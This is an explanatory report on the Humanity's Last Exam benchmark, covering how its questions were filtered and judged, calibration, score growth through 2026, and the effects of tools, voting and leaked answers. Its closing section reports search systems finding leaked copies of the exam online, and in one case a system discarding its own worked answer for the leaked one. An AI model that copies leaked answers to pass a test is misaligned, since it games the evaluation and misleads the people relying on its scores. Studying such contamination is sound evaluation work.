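# Humanity's Last Exam: how fast AI scores rose after January 2025, and how far its answer key can be trusted

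## What is Humanity's Last Exam, and why were the first scores so low?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Anyone can run a model on it and report the model's accuracy, the percentage of questions it answers correctly. HLE has 2,500 questions at the level of a specialist academic. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, released the first version in January 2025. The leading models at the time answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly.

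The organisers wanted a hard test because models had outgrown the older ones. By the time HLE appeared, the leading models scored above 90% on MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions that had once been difficult. When scores are that high, only a few questions separate one model from the next, and some of those questions are faulty, so the benchmark no longer shows which model is better. Researchers call this saturation, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes HLE as a response to it. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, had already seen this happen to MATH, his set of competition-mathematics problems. When Scale AI announced the launch results for HLE, he recalled that the best model scored under 10% on MATH in 2021 and that scores passed 90% three years later.

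### What the questions look like

HLE covers over 100 subjects, but unevenly. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the peer-reviewed account in *Nature* (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE Contributors Consortium, 2026), classifies 41% of the questions as mathematics, 11% as biology and medicine, 10% as computer science, 9% as physics, 9% as humanities and social sciences, 7% as chemistry, 4% as engineering and 9% as other subjects. A model's overall score therefore depends heavily on how well it does in mathematics.

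About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options. The rest are exact-match questions, whose answer is a short text or a number. Around 14% of all questions include an image the model has to read, such as a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone to be translated. The other 86% form the text-only subset, the only part that models unable to process images can take.

One ecology question is about a small, paired, oval bone that hummingbirds have in the sheet of tendon where one of the tail muscles attaches. The test-taker has to say how many paired tendons this bone supports. The answer is a single number, so it is easy to mark, but very few people know it. Many of the mathematics questions are hard because they need a long derivation more than an obscure fact.

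The organisers asked for original questions that a quick web search would not answer, each with a written solution. They barred open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction. They also kept a set of similar questions private. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably learned the public ones in training. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers' leaderboard page, reports no scores on the private set.

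### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They competed for a $500,000 prize pool, which paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

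Before contributors could submit a question, they had to try it on several leading models. Questions with images went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions went to those four and also to o1-mini and o1-preview. The rule depended on the format:

- An exact-match question had to defeat every model.
- A multiple-choice question had to defeat every model but one, to allow for a lucky guess.

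The organisers have also described the multiple-choice rule as requiring that the models together do no better than chance. The two versions nearly agree. With five options, chance is 20%, so one right answer from six models (17%) is below chance, though one from four (25%) is above it.

The platform logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Roughly four in five attempts failed this check, which suggests that most of the experts' original questions could be answered by at least one model. Contributors could also revise their questions, and the organisers encouraged them to change details such as the number of options if a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

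The questions then went through two rounds of human review. In the first, reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field gave each question one to three reviews, mainly to help its author tighten it. About 6,000 questions remained after this round. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set from the questions with good ratings. The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full, and reviewers could stop checking a solution after five minutes. This is relevant to the errors, discussed later, in the answer key (the reference answers used to mark models).

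### How the filter lowers the starting score

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the preprint that introduced the benchmark, that the low scores were partly by design. The filter removes questions that current models can answer, so those models do badly on the remaining ones. Chance has a less obvious effect, because models do not give the same answer every time and the filter tested each question on a particular day.

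If a model can solve a question half the time, it may happen to fail during filtering, and the question then goes into the benchmark. When the same model tries again some months later, it may succeed. Its recorded result on that question then goes from wrong to right, even though the model has not changed.

Now suppose there are 1,000 draft questions, and the model always solves 300, solves each of another 100 half the time, and never solves the other 600. Its accuracy on the drafts is 35%. The filter removes every question the model got right, which is the 300 plus, on average, 50 of the 100. The model's score on the remaining 650 is therefore 0%. On a second run, the same model gets about 25 of them right, or 3.8%.

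If each of the six models in the filter independently solves a question half the time, all six fail only once in 64 tries, so such questions rarely get through. If each solves it one time in ten, all six fail 53% of the time (0.9⁶), so many such questions get through. On a later run, each model again solves about a tenth of them. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, which lets even more through. These chance successes could account for a fair part of the single-digit scores at launch.

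Phan and colleagues concluded that small movements close to zero are weak evidence of progress. At the launch, Summer Yue, director of research at Scale AI, similarly said that randomness could explain why some models began to get a few questions right in the last round of testing.

The filter does not fully explain the low scores, however. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 8.5% on the text-only subset, and Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after HLE, scored 7.8% on the full set. Neither model was in the filter, so the questions were not chosen because these two had failed them. Both were built in similar ways to the filter models and may share their blind spots, but I think the difficulty of the questions also contributed to their low scores.

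### Marking by machine, and calibration

HLE uses a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, instead of human examiners. The organisers instruct each model being tested to give an explanation, a final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. o3-mini then extracts the final answer, compares it with the answer key and returns a yes or a no. It can accept 0.5 where the key has 1/2, and its instructions allow a small margin on numerical answers. They also forbid it to solve the problem itself or to argue for a different answer, so if the key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong.

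Judges make mistakes too, and accepting wrong answers inflates low scores the most. If a judge accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, a model with a true accuracy of 3% scores almost 4%, about a third higher, while a model at 50% gains only half a point. Scale Labs warns that a different judge or prompt can change the result on borderline answers, and asks testers to document which judge and prompt they used.

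The confidence figures feed a second measure, the calibration error. If a model gives a confidence of 70% on a batch of answers, about 70% of them should be right. To measure the shortfall, one sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and combines the gaps as a root mean square (RMS):

calibration error = √( Σ (n_g / N) × (accuracy_g − confidence_g)² )

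Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it gives 90% confidence but gets only 6 right, or 10%, a gap of 80 points. On the other 40 it gives 50% confidence and gets 4 right, also 10%, a gap of 40 points. The weighted sum of the squared gaps is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.448, and its square root is 0.67, so the calibration error is 67%. This is higher than the weighted average of the gaps, 64%, because squaring gives the larger gap extra weight.

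Scale AI reported that o1 had an average confidence of 93% but an accuracy of 8.0%. The organisers treat such overconfidence as a sign of hallucination, which means confidently producing false statements. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* disputes this, arguing that the measure captures only how well a model estimates its chances of being right after it has answered. A model could invent an answer to every question, give each one 0% confidence, and have a perfect calibration error of zero. HLE also gives no credit for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's accuracy.

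### The launch scores

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI reported these no-tools scores (the models had no web search or code execution) for models available at the launch:

| Model | Calibration error | Developer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only subset) | 73% | DeepSeek | 8.5% ± 1.2 |
| o1 | 83% | OpenAI | 8.0% ± 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88% | Google | 4.6% ± 0.8 |
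| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | Anthropic | 4.1% ± 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 89% | OpenAI | 2.7% ± 0.6 |

The top two are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The margins of error are too wide to show which of them did better, and the two models took slightly different versions of the exam. o1 got about 200 questions right and GPT-4o about 68.

Someone who guessed at random on the multiple-choice questions and left the rest blank would score up to 4.8%, or less if some questions have more than five options. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored below 4.8% because the filter favoured multiple-choice questions on which these same models had picked a wrong option.

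The table refers to the revised set of 2,500 questions. The January 2025 release had 3,000, and Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* records an intermediate version with 2,700. The organisers paid outsiders to report serious errors until 21 March 2025 and removed questions with confirmed errors. They also looked for questions that a model got wrong without web search and right with it, checked these by hand, and dropped any whose answers were easy to find online. They replaced some of the removed questions with others from a reserve pool, and finalised the set at 2,500 on 3 April 2025.

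Scores on the original set differed slightly. Every model also scored below 10% on that set, but the organisers reported calibration errors above 80% for all of them, whereas DeepSeek-R1's calibration error is 73% in the revised table. Scale Labs described performance on the two versions as similar.

### What the organisers claimed for it

In the preprint's abstract, Phan and colleagues called HLE the "final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". This claim is narrower than the exam's name, since it covers only tests with short, checkable answers, not other tests of AI such as open-ended research tasks. Even so, the abstract of the January 2026 *Nature* paper drops the phrase and calls HLE "an expert-level closed-ended academic benchmark". The paper's title also drops the name Humanity's Last Exam, though the abstract still uses it.

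In the preprint, Phan and colleagues also thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% on HLE by the end of 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported this as a prediction that models would do so, which is a stronger claim. The *Nature* paper, published after that date, does not include the forecast.

According to both versions of the paper, a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself show that a model could carry out research on its own. Kevin Zhou, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the same distinction at the launch, telling *The New York Times* that taking an exam is very different from working as a physicist.

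## How fast did scores rise, and did any system pass 50% by the end of 2025?

The highest score without tools rose from 8% in January 2025 to 37.5% in November, and reached 59% in June 2026. Systems that could search the web or run code scored higher, and one passed 50% on the full exam on 29 December 2025, two days before the deadline in Phan and colleagues' forecast. No system passed 50% without tools until April 2026.

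### The leading scores

The organisers ran the early no-tools tests themselves, but most later scores come from the companies that built the systems. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* collects with-tools scores from developers' announcements and lists full-set and text-only results separately. Zoom, the video-call company, also competes on it. R&D World (2026) took scores for Anthropic's Claude models, both with and without tools, from the company's system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The latest score in the table below comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch page from September 2026.

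The no-tools scores for Google's Gemini 3 models are less certain because they come from aggregator websites, which copy results from elsewhere and often leave out the test conditions. Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE Full* lists two scores for Gemini 3 Pro, 37.5% and 45.8%. Google's with-tools score was 45.8%, so 37.5% should be the score without tools. The website There's An AI For That lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44.4%, well below the 51.4% that Google reported with tools. It lists the same score for Grok 4 Heavy, but that model had tools.

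Scores in the table are for the full set unless marked, and a dash means only that the table gives no score.

| Date | System | No tools | With tools | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | – | HLE organisers |
| January 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 13.4% (text-only) | – | HLE organisers |
| 2 February 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | – | 26.6% | OpenAI |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | – | 44.4%; 50.7% (text-only) | xAI |
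| By August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | – | HLE organisers |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | – | HLE organisers |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | Google |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 50.0% | OpenAI |
| 29 December 2025 | Zoom Federated AI | – | 53.0%; 55.2% (text-only) | Zoom |
| 10 February 2026 | Poetiq Meta-System | – | 55.0% | Poetiq |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | Google |
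| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | – | 58.7% | OpenAI |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | Anthropic |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 65.0% | OpenAI |

The table omits some short-lived records, and its no-tools column leaves out slower modes, such as Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, that use more computation on each question. Claude Opus 4.7 is missing because its score of 46.9% without tools, reported on 16 April 2026, was ten points below the score Claude Mythos Preview had reached nine days earlier. With 2,500 questions, the 95% margin of error on scores like these is about two points either way, so the last three Claude scores with tools are effectively the same.

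In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, with 55.5% on the text-only subset. Anthropic reported a no-tools score of 59.0% on the full set for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Refusals may explain part of the difference. Fable 5 refused 9% of the HLE questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The run that scored 55.5% used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as the fallback.

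The table has no scores for three newer models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates Fable 5.2's release to 9 November, and OpenAI has since released Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on HLE-Diamond in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis has replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in its index, and HLE-Diamond scores are not comparable with those in the table. OpenAI still reported HLE in September 2026, but left the entry for its own GPT-5.6 Sol blank.

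### The 50% forecast

Phan and colleagues did not say whether the models in their forecast would have tools, or whether a score on the text-only subset would count.

Without tools, no model passed 50% by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5%, and Wizwand lists GPT-5.2 at 34.5% on its highest reasoning setting. The site There's An AI For That ranks Gemini 3 Deep Think below a model that scored 41.4%, so it also fell short of 50%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% a little over three months after the year ended.

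Restricting the no-tools test to text questions would not have changed this. A model that scores 41.4% on the full set answers 1,035 questions correctly. Even if all of those were text questions, it would score 48% on the 2,158 text-only questions.

With tools, the forecast that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025 came true in December. On 11 December OpenAI reported 50.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which is about 1,250 right answers out of 2,500, so a single question could decide whether it exceeded 50%. Google's Gemini Deep Research and the standard GPT-5.2 Thinking, announced the same day, scored 46.4% and 45.5%. Zoom's 53.0% on 29 December is about 75 questions above the halfway mark, which is more than the margin of error.

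However, Zoom's result is weaker evidence for the forecast because Zoom tested its own system, and because that system combines several models, whereas Phan and colleagues wrote about models. The first single model above 50% was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 50.2% on 27 January 2026, only about five questions over half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed 50% more clearly, with 53.1% on 5 February.

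xAI reported on 9 July 2025 that Grok 4 Heavy scored 50.7% on the text-only subset with tools. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking reached 51.0% in its "heavy" mode on 6 November, and DeepWriter, a small company's system, reached 50.9% on 26 November. If these results count, the forecast came true almost six months early.

Grok 4 Heavy's results also show how much scores on the two versions of the test can differ. Its 50.7% on the text-only subset is about 1,094 right answers, and its 44.4% on the full set is about 1,110. If both scores came from the same run, it got only about 16 of the 342 image questions right, or 5%. The same calculation gives Zoom's system 39% on the image questions. Either Grok 4 Heavy was very poor at reading images or xAI ran the two tests under different conditions.

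It seems fairest to judge the forecast by no-tools scores, because those were the only scores Phan and colleagues published with it. By that measure, the forecast was only about three months too optimistic.

### The pace in points and in log-odds

From o1's 8.0% to Gemini 3 Pro's 37.5% is 29.5 points in ten months, or about 3 points a month. Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing progress at different levels, though. Going from 1% to 2% doubles the number of right answers, and going from 98% to 99% halves the number of wrong ones, but going from 50% to 51% changes little. Log-odds allow for this. For an accuracy p, written as a fraction,

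log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

From o1 (8.0%) to Gemini 3 Pro (37.5%), the odds of a right answer rose about sevenfold, from 0.087 to 0.6. The log-odds rose from −2.44 to −0.51, a gain of 1.93, or 0.19 a month. A score of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0.

Suppose a model's score rises by 0.19 in log-odds every month. It would gain about 1.5 percentage points in the first month if it started from 8%, and almost 5 if it started from 50%. Steady progress in log-odds therefore looks like acceleration as scores leave zero and like a slowdown as they approach 100%.

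| Period | Conditions | Change in accuracy | Points per month | Log-odds per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to November 2025 | No tools | 8.0% to 37.5% | 3.0 | 0.19 |
| November 2025 to April 2026 | No tools | 37.5% to 56.8% | 4.2 | 0.17 |
| April to June 2026 | No tools | 56.8% to 59.0% | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| February to December 2025 | With tools | 26.6% to 53.0% | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| December 2025 to April 2026 | With tools | 53.0% to 64.7% | 3.6 | 0.15 |
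| April to September 2026 | With tools | 64.7% to 65.0% | 0.1 | less than 0.01 |

Without tools, progress over the winter sped up by about 40% when measured in percentage points but slowed slightly when measured in log-odds. The speed-up in points is therefore roughly what steady improvement would produce as scores moved toward the middle of the scale. With tools, progress sped up on both measures.

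Much of the gain in early 2026 came from Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 12 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro less than seven weeks after that model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had come three months after Gemini 3 Pro and scored only 7 points higher. After April the pace dropped sharply on both measures. The best with-tools score rose by 0.3 points, or about eight questions, in five months.

Log-odds also have problems at both ends of the HLE scale. Near zero, they magnify small differences, and the launch scores depended partly on chance and on the filter. If o1 had scored 5% instead of 8%, the log-odds gain from o1 to Gemini 3 Pro would be 2.43 instead of 1.93. At the top end, log-odds are calculated as if 100% were attainable, but errors in the answer key make the true ceiling lower, so they somewhat understate progress in 2026.

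### Comparison with FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a revised version of the set. The best score therefore rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points a month over 14 months, or 0.47 a month in log-odds.

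Over the same 14 months, the best with-tools score on HLE rose from 44.4% to 65.0%, or 1.5 points a month (0.06 in log-odds). In log-odds, Tier 4 scores rose about eight times as fast. They also rose more than twice as fast as HLE scores did in their fastest period, the first ten months of scores without tools.

The Tier 4 figure is rough because the percentages in OpenAI's table suggest a set of only about 40 problems, and near 100% one problem changes the log-odds a lot. Even if GPT-6 Astra had missed one more problem, the log-odds would still have risen about seven times as fast on Tier 4 as on HLE. The revision may also have raised the score, since correcting faulty problems makes a near-perfect score possible.

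GPT-6 Astra did much worse on HLE. OpenAI reported 57.2% with tools, behind three Claude models in the same table and slightly below the 58.7% that GPT-5.4 Pro had reached six months earlier. Mathematics questions make up 41% of HLE. If GPT-6 Astra had received credit for all of them, its overall score would mean it got only 27% of the other questions right, which seems too low for a leading model with web search. The judge therefore probably marked a fair number of its mathematics answers wrong too, even though the model had solved almost all of Tier 4.

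### Calibration error

Models also became less overconfident during 2025, but unevenly. At launch, all five models in the previous section's table had calibration errors above 70%. By 7 August 2025, Scale Labs listed 33 models, and 28 of them still had errors of 70% or more. The other five had errors between 34% and 59%, and all five were among the eight most accurate models.

However, more accurate models were not always better calibrated. GPT-5 ranked first in accuracy and had a calibration error of 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second and had an error of 72%, while the third model, with 20.3% accuracy, had an error of 34%.

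Part of the improvement in calibration error comes from higher accuracy alone. A model that always claims 90% confidence has a calibration error of 82% when its accuracy is 8%, and 65% when its accuracy is 25%, even though it is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy rose by 14 points and calibration error fell by 11, so higher accuracy could explain the whole fall. Between o1 and GPT-5, accuracy rose by 17 points and calibration error fell by 33. Higher accuracy explains only about half of that fall, which suggests that GPT-5 also stated lower confidence in its answers.

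## How much of the rise came from reasoning, search tools and test conditions?

Most of the rise came from better models, and much less from search tools. o1, which was available when HLE came out in January 2025, scored 8.0% without tools on the final set of questions. Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools in June 2026 and 64.5% with them. Its score with tools was 56.5 points higher than o1's, and 51 of those points (about 90%) required no web search or code. Those 51 points are harder to divide by cause, because newer models both reason at greater length and know more, and they may also have seen HLE questions in training.

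### Reasoning

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each one. If it has to answer at once, it can do very little computation on a hard problem. A reasoning model can write down an intermediate result, use it in the next step, and start again if the steps contradict each other. This helps more with long derivations than with questions that depend on a fact the model never learned, such as the number of tendons the hummingbird bone supports.

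Phan and colleagues broke the launch scores down by subject. These are no-tools scores on the text-only subset:

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini (high) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 2.3% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 18.6% |
| Physics | 1.5% | 6.9% | 5.4% | 15.3% |
| Biology and medicine | 5.0% | 8.1% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| Chemistry | 2.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| Computer science | 0.9% | 8.4% | 7.5% | 8.4% |
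| Engineering | 1.6% | 4.8% | 14.5% | 6.5% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 2.6% | 8.8% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| Other | 2.3% | 8.0% | 7.4% | 6.9% |

o3-mini beat o1 by 11 points in mathematics and 8 in physics, but scored lower in the humanities. Weighted by each subject's share of the full exam, mathematics accounts for about 90% of o3-mini's overall lead. o3-mini is a smaller model and probably stores fewer facts, which would explain why its advantage disappears outside mathematics and physics. The humanities gap is only about seven questions, though, so it could also be chance.

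The difficulty filter probably exaggerates the gap in mathematics, since contributors had to discard questions that o1 solved but did not test questions on o3-mini. But the filter is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because DeepSeek-R1 was not used in the filter either and scored only 9.1%.

By contrast, o1 scored higher than GPT-4o in all eight subjects, with its largest gain in chemistry. Reasoning may therefore help with more than mathematics, although the two models differ in other ways and both were used to filter the questions.

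Longer reasoning also takes more computing. Every reasoning model that Phan and colleagues tested wrote far more tokens than the other models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* sorted the answers of six later reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by length. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling in length up to about 16,000 tokens (2¹⁴), then fell.

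The data do not quite support the organisers' conclusion that a larger reasoning budget is not always better, because the long and short answers were mostly to different questions. A model may write 30,000 tokens because it is stuck, in which case the question's difficulty causes both the length and the wrong answer. Testing whether extra reasoning does harm would require giving the same model the same questions with different length limits.

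### How a deep-research system answers a question

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a system built on a version of o3. OpenAI trained it on browsing and reasoning tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed. It spends 5 to 30 minutes on a query. Given the hummingbird question, it would work roughly like this:

1. It works out what it needs to know and writes a search query, perhaps the Latin name of the tail muscle plus "hummingbird".
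2. It opens the promising results and reads them, including images and PDFs.
3. It changes course in response to what it finds. If a paper on bird tails cites an older dissection study, it looks for that study.
4. If the question needs a calculation or a data analysis, it writes and runs Python code.
5. When it has enough evidence, it writes its answer.

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) includes a record of a real search, for a popular post about a word puzzle involving legs. Grok 4 began with a general search, learned from the results which newspaper puzzle people were discussing, and looked up that puzzle's answers. It then searched again with narrower dates and a minimum number of likes. An ordinary search engine leaves these later steps to the user.

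OpenAI reported 26.6% for deep research and 9.1% for o1, both on the earlier version of HLE with about 3,000 questions. Search explains only part of that 17.5-point gap, because deep research also used a better model, an early version of o3. The finished o3 later scored about 21% without tools. If the early o3 was equally good, the better model accounts for about 12 points, or two-thirds of the gap.

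OpenAI found the largest gains over o1 in chemistry, mathematics, and the humanities and social sciences. o3-mini had not improved on o1 in the humanities, so search may have supplied facts that reasoning alone could not.

### What tools added

Testing the same model with and without tools gives a cleaner comparison. The scores below for Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 come from *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The other with-tools scores are developers' figures collected by Zoom. The no-tools score for GPT-5 comes from the organisers, and those for the Gemini 3 models come from aggregator websites, so these three pairs are less certain. The last column shows the proportion by which each model's total number of wrong answers fell when it used tools.

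| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 21.0% | 24.9% | 3.9 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 26.9% | 5.3 | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 35.2% | 9.9 | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
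| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9% | 54.7% | 7.8 | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |

From GPT-5 onwards, tools removed 13% to 18% of errors, with no clear trend. The gain in points from tools has mostly shrunk because newer models make fewer errors to fix.

Grok 4 gained far more from tools than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did. xAI credits its training, which used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to search or run code. Leaked answers may also have contributed, since Zoom found no mention of xAI filtering them out.

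### Searching on a test meant to resist lookup

Before finalising HLE in April 2025, Phan and colleagues removed questions that were easy to look up. They found these by comparing answers with and without web search, using GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o with search and Perplexity's Sonar models.

These were quick search systems, so they would usually have missed an answer that took twenty minutes of reading to find. The organisers' instructions to reviewers also permitted such questions, defining "found online" as found by a simple search and allowing answers from research papers, journals and books. A with-tools score therefore measures a system's knowledge and reasoning, and also how well it finds and uses specialist literature.

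Code probably helps less on HLE than on many other tests. Reviewers had instructions to give lower scores to questions that were hard only because they needed a large calculation or a computer program.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) argue that tests like HLE are a poor way to evaluate search systems, because the questions do not require recent information and the marking ignores how well a system searches. They prefer tests designed for browsing, such as BrowseComp. Yet in their own experiments, Perplexity's deep-research system, Sonar Deep Research, was roughly three times as accurate on HLE with search as without it.

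### Several attempts at once

Some systems work on a question several times in parallel and combine the results. xAI describes Grok 4 Heavy as considering multiple hypotheses at once, and its page shows several agents working side by side for about ten minutes. Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them, while Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4% with tools. Tools therefore account for 13.2 points of the 19-point difference between the lowest and highest scores, and the heavier mode accounts for the other 5.8.

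A simple way to combine attempts is to take the most common answer. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on some question and makes three attempts. If its wrong answers are always different, at least two attempts agree on the right answer 35% of the time. Another 43% of the time, exactly one attempt is right, and choosing among the three answers at random gives the right one a third of the time. Accuracy therefore rises from 40% to about 50%. But if the model always makes the same mistake, accuracy falls to 35%, because the wrong answer is the most common one whenever at least two attempts are wrong.

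Voting, which takes a model's most common answer over many attempts, should work best on exact-match questions, where wrong answers can vary widely, and worst where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. On GAIA, a test of practical web research, OpenAI's deep research scored 67.4% with one attempt and 72.6% with a consensus of 64 attempts.

Zoom's leaderboard has several more pairs, all with tools:

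| Standard system | Heavier mode | Scores | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 Pro | 35.2% to 42.0% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro | 45.5% to 50.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 52.1% to 58.7% | 6.6 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Muse Spark (Contemplating) | 50.4% to 58.4% | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (text-only) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Heavy) | 44.9% to 51.0% | 6.1 |

These modes may do more than run several attempts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes GPT-5 Pro as reasoning for longer and also using parallel computation. Using more computation on each question added 4.5 to 8 points, about as much as tools added for most recent models. Several of the 2025 and early 2026 records came from such modes, so comparing one of those scores with a standard model's score overstates the difference between the underlying models.

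### Judges, prompts and question sets

Two organisations can also get different scores for the same model. The HLE organisers measured 25.3% for GPT-5, plus or minus 1.7 points. *GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam*, by the model-evaluation company LayerLens, gives 21.7%. The 3.6-point gap is nearly as large as the gain o3 got from tools. A different judge, prompt, reasoning setting or limit on answer length could have caused the gap.

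The judge matters most when an answer is nearly right or in an unusual form. If one judge is stricter than another about rounding and rejects 25 more answers, or 1% of the questions, the score falls by one percentage point. The organisers had this problem while building the exam. They warned reviewers that the automatic check sometimes marked a model's correct answer as wrong, which let through questions that should have been filtered out.

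The choice of question set had a larger effect. o1 scored 9.1% on the earlier version in OpenAI's table and 8.0% on the final one. Models available at launch scored almost the same on the text-only subset as on the full set (7.8% and 8.0% for o1), but by 2026 text-only scores were usually higher. Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 51.8% on the text-only subset and 50.2% on the full set.

Zoom says it started its leaderboard because published records were so confusing that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would all get the current record wrong if asked. It blames three practices: the official leaderboard excludes tool use, other leaderboards mix full-set and text-only scores, and some developers do not filter out leaked answers.

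Reports of Grok 4 Heavy's scores show how the confusion arises. xAI's announcement calls it the first model to score 50% on HLE, and mentions only further down the page that this was on the text-only subset. Han and colleagues then quoted the text-only score, 50.7%, as the record for the full 2,500-question exam, beside other models' full-set scores. The DeepLearning.AI article gives the correct full-set score, 44.4%, but says it was achieved without tools, whereas xAI's chart is labelled "with Python and Internet tools".

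Zoom's leaderboard has mistakes too. It lists OpenAI's deep research among the results on the 2,500-question version of the exam, although OpenAI tested it two months before that version existed. It also dates GPT-5 to December 2025, four months after its release.

### Leaked answers

A model with web access may find the exam and its answers online. The US standards institute NIST calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from training contamination, in which a model has already learned the questions. The organisers require users to request access to the HLE dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, but other people have posted copies there without restrictions.

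Han and colleagues measured the effect in May and June 2025 by giving HLE to three Perplexity systems (Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research) and recording every web page they retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if the address of any page retrieved for it contained both "huggingface" and "hle". By this measure, each system found a copy of the exam on about 3.4% of the questions, or 80 to 86 of them. In one case, a system worked out an answer, found a different one in the leaked copy and gave that instead.

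Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was 20 points higher. To check whether those questions were just easier, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If the 15% means percentage points, the leak added about half a point to the score on the whole exam, or 13 questions.

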